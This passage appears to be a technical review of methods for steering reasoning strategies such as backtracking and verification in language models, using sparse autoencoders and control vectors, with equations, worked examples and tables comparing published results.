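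The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but two of the features lowered accuracy on GPQA by 18 and 24 percentage points. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give about 25 per cent, so a score of 13.6 per cent suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the vector was strong enough to damage the text. The test used a single strength and measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether weaker steering would have changed how the model reasons.

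### What steering after the last layer can do

The point where SAE-Steering adds its vector partly answers this question. After the last layer, only the rescaling and the unembedding remain. The rescaling divides the hidden state by r, the typical size of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant.

Let p be the result of multiplying the feature's direction by those constants and by the unembedding matrix. It contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. If ℓ stands for the logits without steering, the steered logits are

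ℓ′ = (r/r′)ℓ + (α/r′)p

where r′ is the typical size of the entries after steering. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which of them is highest, so the model's first choice is the token with the highest value of

ℓ + (α/r)p

The pattern p is the same at every token, whatever the model is writing about, though its scale varies slightly with r. In the tests of control effectiveness, the model always chose the most likely token, so steering had exactly the same effect as adding this pattern to the word scores.

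The paper's equations omit the rescaling. If the code adds the vector after that step, the shift is exactly constant. If it adds the vector to the input of the last layer, that layer still processes the vector, and the derivation holds only approximately.

Attention at later tokens doesn't use the altered hidden state, because it uses only the states that enter each layer. For a given text, every layer therefore computes the same thing with or without steering. The vector can make the model more doubtful or help it notice a mistake only by changing the words the model writes.

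A constant push can still look sensitive to context. Suppose the model is working on the problem with the 12 pens, and the pattern adds 1.5 to the score of "Earlier" and nothing to the other words. The scores in this table are invented.

| Next word | After "12 × £2 = £24." | With steering | After "12 × £" | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Earlier | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
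| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

At the end of a step, steering makes "Earlier" more likely than "So" as the next token. In the middle of a calculation, the steering is just as strong, but "2" remains far more likely than "Earlier". Steering therefore takes effect where the model was already close to changing direction, and the unsteered network determines when that happens.

The model also has to supply the content that follows a word like "Earlier". It might continue with "I took £2 as the price of one pen, which is wrong", or it might just repeat a correct result. An example from Fang and colleagues looks more like repetition. Steered towards backtracking on a geometry problem, the model wrote "let me recall that in the initial calculation ...". "Initial" is one of the four keywords for backtracking, but the area is correct, and the model doesn't identify any mistake in that calculation.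 It then rejects the idea that another triangle could have the same area, so whether the passage counts as backtracking is a matter of judgement.

### Boosting keywords or a whole pattern

Fang and colleagues' main evidence that their features go beyond keywords is that Logit Boosting performs poorly. This rules out the simplest word-based explanation, that a feature is equivalent to its short list of keywords.

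The comparison with Logit Boosting doesn't rule out that the SAE feature works by favouring a wider set of words, since the pattern p changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. When Logit Boosting produced "m=another value", the boosted word appeared in the middle of an equation, where it made no sense. The SAE feature made the model begin a sentence with "Alternatively", which isn't among the keywords for verification. A pattern that favours words for opening a new line of thought will be more effective than one that favours "another" wherever it can occur, even though both act on word scores.

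The effect also depends on the size of the boost, because a small boost rarely changes which word is chosen and a large one forces the boosted word into unsuitable places. Fang and colleagues describe a search for the best strength for their features, but not for Logit Boosting.

Researchers could measure how many words the effect requires. They would calculate p for the best verification feature and add only its 10 largest entries to the logits, then repeat this with the largest 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If 10 entries were enough to match SAE-Steering, the feature would be little more than a better list of keywords. A feature that required thousands would encode a broad style of writing, which is closer to what people mean by a strategy.

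The same pattern would give a first check for off-target effects without generating new text. The logit matrix from the first stage of SAE-Steering already shows how much the backtracking feature raises the logits of "assume", "another" and the keywords of the other strategies. A feature that clearly raises several sets of keywords is likely to be mixed.

Fang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, where features from about layer 20 onwards also controlled strategies well. Later layers process those vectors, so the derivation for the last layer no longer applies. But each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a vector added after layer 23 is still present at the end and shifts the word scores. All the tested features had also passed the keyword stage, so they point towards the right words. Their success could come from this direct effect on the word scores, from what the later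 layers do with the vector, or from both.

Researchers could separate the two routes by adding the vector after layer 23 and subtracting it after the last layer. This would cancel the vector's direct effect on the word scores and leave only its effect through the layers in between. If the model still verified its answers more often, the feature would be doing more than promoting words.

### Vectors that act through later layers

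Ordinary control vectors in the middle of a model provide better evidence for an effect beyond word scores. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues studied the distilled Llama model and Llama 3.1, the base model DeepSeek made it from. They had GPT-4o mark where the distilled model backtracked in 300 reasoning traces, and computed difference-of-means vectors after layer 10.

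The most effective vectors came from hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. At that point the model isn't yet choosing the word "Wait".

Ward and colleagues ran the same traces through the base model and the distilled model and got a vector from each. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, against a typical 0.016 for random directions, so they probably capture much the same thing. Either vector made the distilled model write more backtracking words, but neither had this effect in the base model.

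The base model's vector doesn't simply promote words, since its average dot product with the unembedding columns for tokens containing "wait" or "but" was not significantly positive. The difference between the two models is further evidence of this, because a direct push towards "Wait" should make the word at least somewhat more common in the base model too. More likely, later layers of the distilled model learned to turn this signal into backtracking.

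The later-layer vectors do point towards those words, but they steer more weakly. This fits the idea that late vectors mainly make the words themselves more likely, while earlier ones affect the process that leads to the words. However, the comparison may favour layer 10, because Ward and colleagues chose the distance of 8 to 13 tokens by testing that layer and then kept the same distance for the rest of their analysis. A different distance might suit later layers better.

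Their measure of backtracking is also a word count, the share of words in the response that are "wait" or "hmm". They compared this count with judgements by GPT-4o and by people and found it acceptable, but it is weaker evidence than a judgement of whether the steered model abandoned an approach. Adding random noise to the hidden states also made "Wait" more common, though much less than the backtracking vector did.

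The vector also does not correspond exactly to backtracking. It is present to some degree in hidden states throughout a trace, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or continues as before when it is present. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals the model combines. A vector whose effect goes beyond a strategy's typical words may therefore still not be the model's representation of that strategy.

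The results of Ma and colleagues also suggest that the last layer is an unpromising place to look for such a representation. They measured how much of each feature's activity in Gemma 3 4B came from the 30 tokens that activated it most. Features in early and late layers depended more on particular tokens than features in the middle layers did.

### When suppressing a feature damages the format

Middle-layer features can have effects that have little to do with any strategy. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE after layer 13 of a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They selected the three features with the highest total activation on easy mathematics problems and weakened them by 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent while the model was reasoning.

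Weakening the features consistently damaged the model's LaTeX formulas and the box meant for its final answer. Suppressing feature 28634 also made the model write longer responses, with more remarks about its own reasoning but more repetition and less information. Suppressing other features reduced the number of such remarks but still damaged the formatting.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents reasoning and formatting in overlapping ways. If so, even a feature from a sparse dictionary can combine a way of reasoning with a way of writing it down, and steering either would disturb the other.

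The way the features were selected allows a simpler explanation. Selecting for high total activation favors features that contribute a great deal to the hidden state, whether or not they are specific to reasoning. Feature 4416 alone accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and for all 100 on hard ones. Removing such a large component may disrupt many abilities at once, as removing a random component of the same size might. Comparing the effect of suppressing a feature chosen for backtracking with that of a random change of equal size would show more directly whether strategies and formatting share a representation.

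## Other ways to obtain a cleaner control direction

Fang and colleagues look for a clean direction by decomposing hidden states. Other researchers decompose the control vector itself, analyse whole reasoning steps instead of tokens, or choose a different vector for each point in the reasoning. Many of these methods were developed for other targets, so it isn't always clear how well they would work for reasoning strategies.

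### Decomposing the control vector

A difference of means is an average of many individual differences, and those differences vary. Some backtracking passages differ from the comparison passages only in backtracking, and others also in uncertainty. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use this variation to take the vector apart. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, has four steps:

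1. Record the model's hidden state at every token of the positive and comparison responses.
2. Pair each positive state with the most similar comparison state in the same batch, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Train a small SAE on the differences.
4. Steer with each of the SAE's directions, have a language model describe what changes, and keep the directions whose descriptions are relevant, accurate and distinct.

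The SAE has only 16 features, with four active on average. Its decoder has no constant. In an ordinary SAE, the constant tends towards the average input. Here that average is roughly the control vector, so a constant would absorb the vector the researchers want to decompose.

The pairing may matter as much as the SAE. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, comparing the 100 backtracking passages with the other 900 gave a vector with half as much uncertainty as backtracking, b + 0.5u. Pairing would match each uncertain backtracking passage with an uncertain passage from the 900, and each confident one with a confident one, so the difference within every pair would be b. Any other concept shared by the two passages in a pair would also cancel, even if nobody had labelled it.

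But pairing also makes missed labels more harmful. Backtracking passages that the labeller misses end up in the comparison set. They are the closest matches for the correctly labelled passages, so subtracting them cancels the backtracking signal.

In the main example, the positive texts came from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and the comparison texts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The four directions that passed the filter at layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications.

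Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent a vector's effect was by steering the model with it on 128 general instructions. A language model named the most prominent new concept in each response, and the researchers averaged the similarity in meaning between these names. They also replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds orthogonal directions that account for as much of the differences as possible, without requiring sparsity. The table shows the results for the medical data, with the number of directions that passed the filter in brackets.

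| Model and layer | Difference of means | SAE directions | SVD directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) |

Both methods found directions with more consistent effects than the difference of means. SVD scored higher than the SAE in three of the four cases, so sparsity is not essential for consistency. But several SVD directions were largely unrelated to medicine, such as those for climate change and neural networks. Adding features gave finer distinctions with the SAE but not with SVD.

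Hiramatsu and colleagues also applied the same filter to randomly chosen individual differences, a control that Fang and colleagues' comparison lacks. Filtering explained part of the improvement, but in most settings the SAE gave more relevant directions and more consistent effects than the random candidates.

A consistent effect can be trivial. A vector that only promoted a single word would score very well, and one of the directions in the Llama model did correspond to frequent use of the word "patients". On a second dataset, which contrasts unsafe responses with safe ones, one component of the ordinary vector worked against the vector's intended effect.

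The experiments don't cover reasoning strategies. The method might have trouble separating the target from a concept that appears only with it. For example, if a particular kind of doubt occurred only during backtracking, pairing couldn't cancel it, and the SAE would tend to learn one direction for backtracking and another for backtracking with doubt.

### When differences reveal the underlying concepts

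Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, also train an autoencoder on differences, but the pairs of texts need no labels and may differ in several unknown concepts. They prove that it recovers the direction of every concept that changes, up to order and scale, under four conditions:

- Each hidden state is a linear combination of concept directions.
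- None of the changing concepts has a direction that is a combination of the others, so there can't be more of them than the hidden state has dimensions.
- The changes are varied enough to span all the changing concepts.
- For any concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include, between them, changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

The proof also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly one feature per changing concept, and that it uses no more features on average than there are real changes.

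The fourth condition concerns which concepts change together rather than which occur together, and this could help with absorption. In the earlier example, a model never goes back to an earlier step (b) without noticing a mistake (n), so an ordinary SAE tends to learn n + b as a single direction. But b can change alone, as when the model notices a mistake in both texts and goes back in only one. The difference is then b.

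The sizes of the changes have to vary. If n and b always changed by equal amounts when they changed together, a single feature for n + b could describe every joint change. That feature is not enough if one changes by 0.7 and the other by 0.9.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. They measured how closely the features tracked the labelled concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. They compared the method with ordinary SAEs and a linear probe, which uses the labels.

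| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage was largest for correlated concepts, which is encouraging for backtracking and uncertainty. But each pair in that dataset differed in at most one of the two concepts, so the data already separated them. On the more realistic data, the advantage over the best ordinary SAE was small, and the labelled probe did far better for sycophancy and refusal.

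Two passages of reasoning usually differ in the problem, the numbers and the wording as well as the strategy, and nobody knows how many concepts that involves. Joshi and colleagues used as many features as the hidden state has dimensions in their experiments on language models. They found that when there were more features than changing concepts, the features tracked the concepts much less well, but steering became more accurate. They did not test reasoning strategies or claim that their method is always better than ordinary SAEs.

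### From tokens to reasoning steps

A strategy can extend over several sentences, while an ordinary SAE analyses one token at a time. In the problem with the 12 pens, "four packs hold 12 pens" could be part of the first calculation or a check of its result, depending on what came before. Attention can bring that earlier context into the hidden state at "12", but it may be weakly represented there compared with the content of the current word.

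Suppose verification contributes 0.2 to the hidden state at each of 25 tokens, and each token also contributes 1 along its own direction. At any single token, a sparse code will favour the token's own direction over verification. Averaging over all 25 tokens leaves verification's contribution at 0.2 but reduces each token's own contribution to 1/25, or 0.04, so verification becomes the largest component.

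*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) applies an SAE to reasoning steps and treats each decoder direction as a "reasoning vector". Researchers don't have to list the behaviours in advance, but the method assumes that each basic behaviour corresponds to one direction. Using whole steps also doesn't remove the SAE's bias toward recurring cues, so a phrase that appears in every verification step could still dominate the feature for verification.

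Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, changed the architecture as well. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier text and the current step and compresses the step into a sparse vector. A second language model, the decoder, then has to reproduce the step from this vector and the earlier text. The decoder already has the earlier text, so the vector only needs to contain what the step adds. For the step "Another way: £8 buys four packs", for example, the vector doesn't need to store the £8 if the previous line ends with that answer.

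They tested whether simple classifiers could predict properties of a step from these vectors. The table compares them with ordinary SAEs that analyse tokens.

| Features | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 | Error in predicted length, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 33.3 |
| Token SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 31.6 |
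| Token SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 30.3 |
| Step SAE, Qwen version | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 1.9 |
| Step SAE, Llama version | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 1.6 |

The step vectors predicted length much better, which is unsurprising because the decoder needs the length to reproduce the step. Their advantage in predicting whether a step is logical is more relevant to strategies. For correctness on MATH-500, however, features from the last token alone did as well as the step vectors, so the end of a step evidently contains information about at least some of the step's properties.

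Yang and colleagues conclude from the results on correctness that language models have some information about whether a step is right before they write it. But the encoder receives the finished step, so the classifier could be detecting correctness from the text rather than from information the model had beforehand.

The main limitation for steering is that these vectors come from models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters that encode written solutions. A separate reasoning model, such as the distilled Llama, has a different hidden-state space, so the vectors can't simply be added to its hidden states. Another limitation is that the classifiers predicted properties such as correctness rather than whether a step was backtracking or planning.

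### Combining a few features with the help of labels

SAE-SSV (He et al., 2025) uses labels to fit a control vector within a small set of SAE features. This constrains the vector more than a difference of means, which can have components in any direction, but less than SAE-Steering, which uses a single feature.

Restricting the vector to a few features can remove many small unwanted components. Suppose a difference-of-means vector contains backtracking with a weight of 0.9, uncertainty with 0.45 and ten other concepts with 0.3 each. If the directions are orthogonal, backtracking accounts for 42 per cent of the vector's squared length. Keeping only backtracking and uncertainty raises backtracking's share to 80 per cent.

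Combining features can also separate concepts that the SAE has learned as a single feature. If the dictionary contains b + u and u but not the clean backtracking vector b, subtracting u from b + u recovers it.

This subtraction depends on the labels, though. If uncertain passages are more likely to contain backtracking, uncertainty helps to predict the label, so a vector fitted to distinguish the two sets of passages may retain it. Mislabelling uncertain passages as backtracking would strengthen this effect.

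### Choosing a vector for the current state

All the methods so far produce vectors that stay fixed throughout a response. This may be too rigid if the most useful next step depends on the situation. For example, the model might need to backtrack after a wrong result but plan before it has any result. A single vector averaged over both situations would promote both strategies everywhere.

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, by Zhang, Shang and colleagues, describes a method that builds a bank of vectors and selects from it as the model reasons. The researchers generated solutions to 200 mathematics problems and divided them into steps at blank lines. They found the 20% of step boundaries where the model was least certain of its next token.

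At each of these points, the model wrote 32 possible next steps, and a language model judged which ones made meaningful progress. The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state of the unsuccessful steps from the average hidden state of each successful one. Because all 32 steps follow the same text, the problem and the earlier reasoning largely cancel out. The model itself thus produces something close to the matched examples that are hard to write by hand.

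The researchers grouped the starting points into regions by their hidden states, then grouped the differences within each region to obtain several vectors. During a new response, the method intervenes only where the next token is uncertain enough. It finds the region closest to the current hidden state, picks one of that region's vectors at random and adds it throughout the next step.

The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt, followed by the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

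| Model and test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 42.5% / 63.3% | 49.2% / 76.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 33.3% / 46.7% | 40.8% / 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 70.8% / 76.7% | 76.7% / 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 63.3% / 70.0% | 70.0% / 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 94.5% / 97.2% | 95.2% / 98.4% |

On the AIME tests, the improvement over four attempts is three to five problems out of 30. Across nine test sets, removing the match between the vector and the current state hurt performance more than removing any other component, by up to 5 per cent in relative terms. This suggests a direction that helps in one situation may not help in another.

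According to the equations, each vector has length 1 and the steering strength never exceeds 1. Yet *VERS* reports that hidden states in Qwen3-1.7B have an average length of about 900 after layer 20, which is about the depth where Zhang and colleagues found steering most effective in that model. Unless the code rescales the vectors, the method changes each hidden state by at most about 0.1%, which makes the large improvements harder to explain.

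Zhang and colleagues steered reasoning models towards progress rather than a named strategy. Progress can involve any of Fang and colleagues' five strategies, and the clusters don't necessarily separate them. The method would be straightforward to adapt in principle, since the judge could label each of the 32 continuations by strategy instead. The main difficulty would be finding points where the model sometimes backtracks and sometimes doesn't.

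### Editing a description of the hidden state

*VERS*, a method by Ihor Vitenko, uses words to specify the desired change. It relies on a natural language autoencoder, in which one model writes a text description of a hidden state and another reconstructs the hidden state from that text.

Vitenko took a single reasoning trace from Qwen3-1.7B and found 35 points just before the model expressed doubt. The first model described the hidden state at each point, and each description ended with a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution continues, left the rest of the description unchanged, and reconstructed the hidden state from both versions. The control vector is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, averaged over the 35 points. The method adds this vector at paragraph breaks during reasoning. It still uses one fixed direction,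 but obtains it from edited text instead of contrasting sets of examples.

When Vitenko applied one edit at one paragraph break, the effect was roughly what the edit's wording implied. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Change to the hidden state | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
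| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Over whole responses, the averaged vector reduced token use by 45.8 per cent on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, it reduced token use by 31.3 per cent and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points overall and 8.2 points on the hardest problems. An ordinary difference of means reduced token use on MATH-500 by 20.1 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. A prompt asking for concise solutions was a strong alternative, reducing token use on GSM8K by 34.9 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

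Edited text doesn't guarantee a clean direction. The autoencoder explains 63 per cent of the variance in hidden states from web pages and chats, but only 30 per cent in those from reasoning traces. The vectors also varied more with the wording of the edit than with the trace. Five paraphrases of the same continuation produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.75, while vectors built from different traces had similarities of at least 0.93.

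In one comparison, the vector from edited text and the difference-of-means vector each removed about 90 per cent of the paragraphs that began with doubt. The edited-text vector shortened the median reasoning by 55 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the difference-of-means vector. It must therefore do more than remove visible doubt. It may suppress checks that lack a marker such as "Wait", or shorten other parts of the reasoning.

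Subtracting the vector at a quarter of the usual strength increased doubt paragraphs from 28.7 to 53.2 per response, but a vector built from the edit predicting doubt had no clear effect on this number. Although the two edits had opposite meanings, their vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. This may be because the hidden states came from points just before the model expressed doubt, so they already contained most of what the second edit was meant to add.

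*VERS* also tests whether steering is fine-grained enough to remove redundant checks and keep useful ones. A check counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, which happened in only 1.8 per cent of cases. The hidden states contained some information about whether a check would be useful, since a simple classifier could rank a point before a useful check above another point 84 per cent of the time.

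A vector built only from redundant checks was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Skipping the steering wherever the classifier predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than skipping the same share of points at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

Of the methods in this section, this one has the most direct evidence on steering behaviour related to backtracking and verification. It also shows that a clean direction for checking would still be far from useful control. The vector can reduce checking in general, but getting a model to skip only pointless checks requires distinguishing them from the ones that catch mistakes.

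### Separating strategies in whole answers

It is also possible to separate strategies without looking for directions in existing hidden states. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, start from the distribution of answers that a model gives to a problem. If it solves some problems by two different methods, this distribution mixes them. They train a "router" that chooses a code z for each problem and a "generator" that writes an answer given the problem and z:

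p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

Here x is the problem, y is the answer, r is the router and g is the generator. Together, the router and generator should reproduce the original model's answers, and different values of z should produce different strategies.

However, the equation also holds if the generator ignores the code z. Suppose the original model solves the pens problem by counting packs 70 per cent of the time and by finding the price of one pen 30 per cent of the time. The code could determine which method the generator uses, or the generator could choose at random regardless of the code. Both give the same distribution of answers, but the second requires no learning because the original model already does it. With the standard training objective, the generator continued to ignore the code.

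Altabaa and Lafferty therefore give more weight to tokens that the original model finds hard to predict. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens. The token that commits to a method has a probability of 0.3, and the other 19 have a probability of 0.99 each. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 1.20 for the method token and 0.01 for each of the others. The method token accounts for 5 per cent of the training signal under uniform weighting and 86 per cent if the weights are proportional to surprisal.

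They tested this on six kinds of algorithmic task, including sorting, finding a path through a grid and solving linear equations. To check whether a code had a stable meaning, they reused it from one problem on another and compared the procedures in the two answers. The new objective produced codes that carried over to related problems, while the answers remained close to the original distribution. When they instead gave more weight to predictable tokens, the codes became less consistent.

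The same code could correspond to different strategies in different kinds of task, so the method didn't find a universal setting for each strategy. The tasks also had clearly defined procedures. In ordinary reasoning, the choice between "Wait" and "Hmm" can be as unpredictable as the choice of method, and the code might capture the choice of word instead of the method.

Backtracking and verification also differ from the strategies of Fang and colleagues because they occur at particular points in an answer, while sorting a list by one algorithm is a plan for the whole answer. A code chosen at the start might make the model backtrack more overall, but it couldn't control when the model backtracks. Controlling the timing would require a new code for each step.

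### What each method leaves mixed

The methods address different causes of mixing, and none of them covers all of these causes.

| Method | What it can separate | What can remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Vector Dissection | Concepts combined in a difference of means | Concepts that occur only with the target |
| Sparse shift autoencoders | Concepts that often occur together but can change separately | Concepts that always change together |
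| Step-level SAEs | A strategy and the words at individual tokens | A strategy and phrases that recur in its steps |
| SAE-SSV | The target and many small unwanted components | Concepts that help predict the label |
| State-conditioned steering | Directions suited to different situations | Strategies that make progress in the same situation |
| *VERS* | A described change and other differences between example sets | Useful and redundant checks |
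| Strategy-conditioned answers | Methods for solving a whole problem | Strategies within one answer |

Cleaner directions also don't remove dependencies in the model itself, such as the link between low confidence and backtracking. Choosing when to steer could limit the side effects of these dependencies to points where they are desirable, but this can be difficult, as the failed attempt to protect useful checks shows.

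Some of these methods could be combined. The 32 continuations that Zhang and colleagues sample at each point form 496 pairs, all with the same problem and earlier text. A sparse shift autoencoder trained on the differences within these pairs would have far fewer irrelevant changes to represent than one trained on random passages. To separate backtracking from uncertainty, it would need some pairs that differ only in backtracking and others that differ only in uncertainty.
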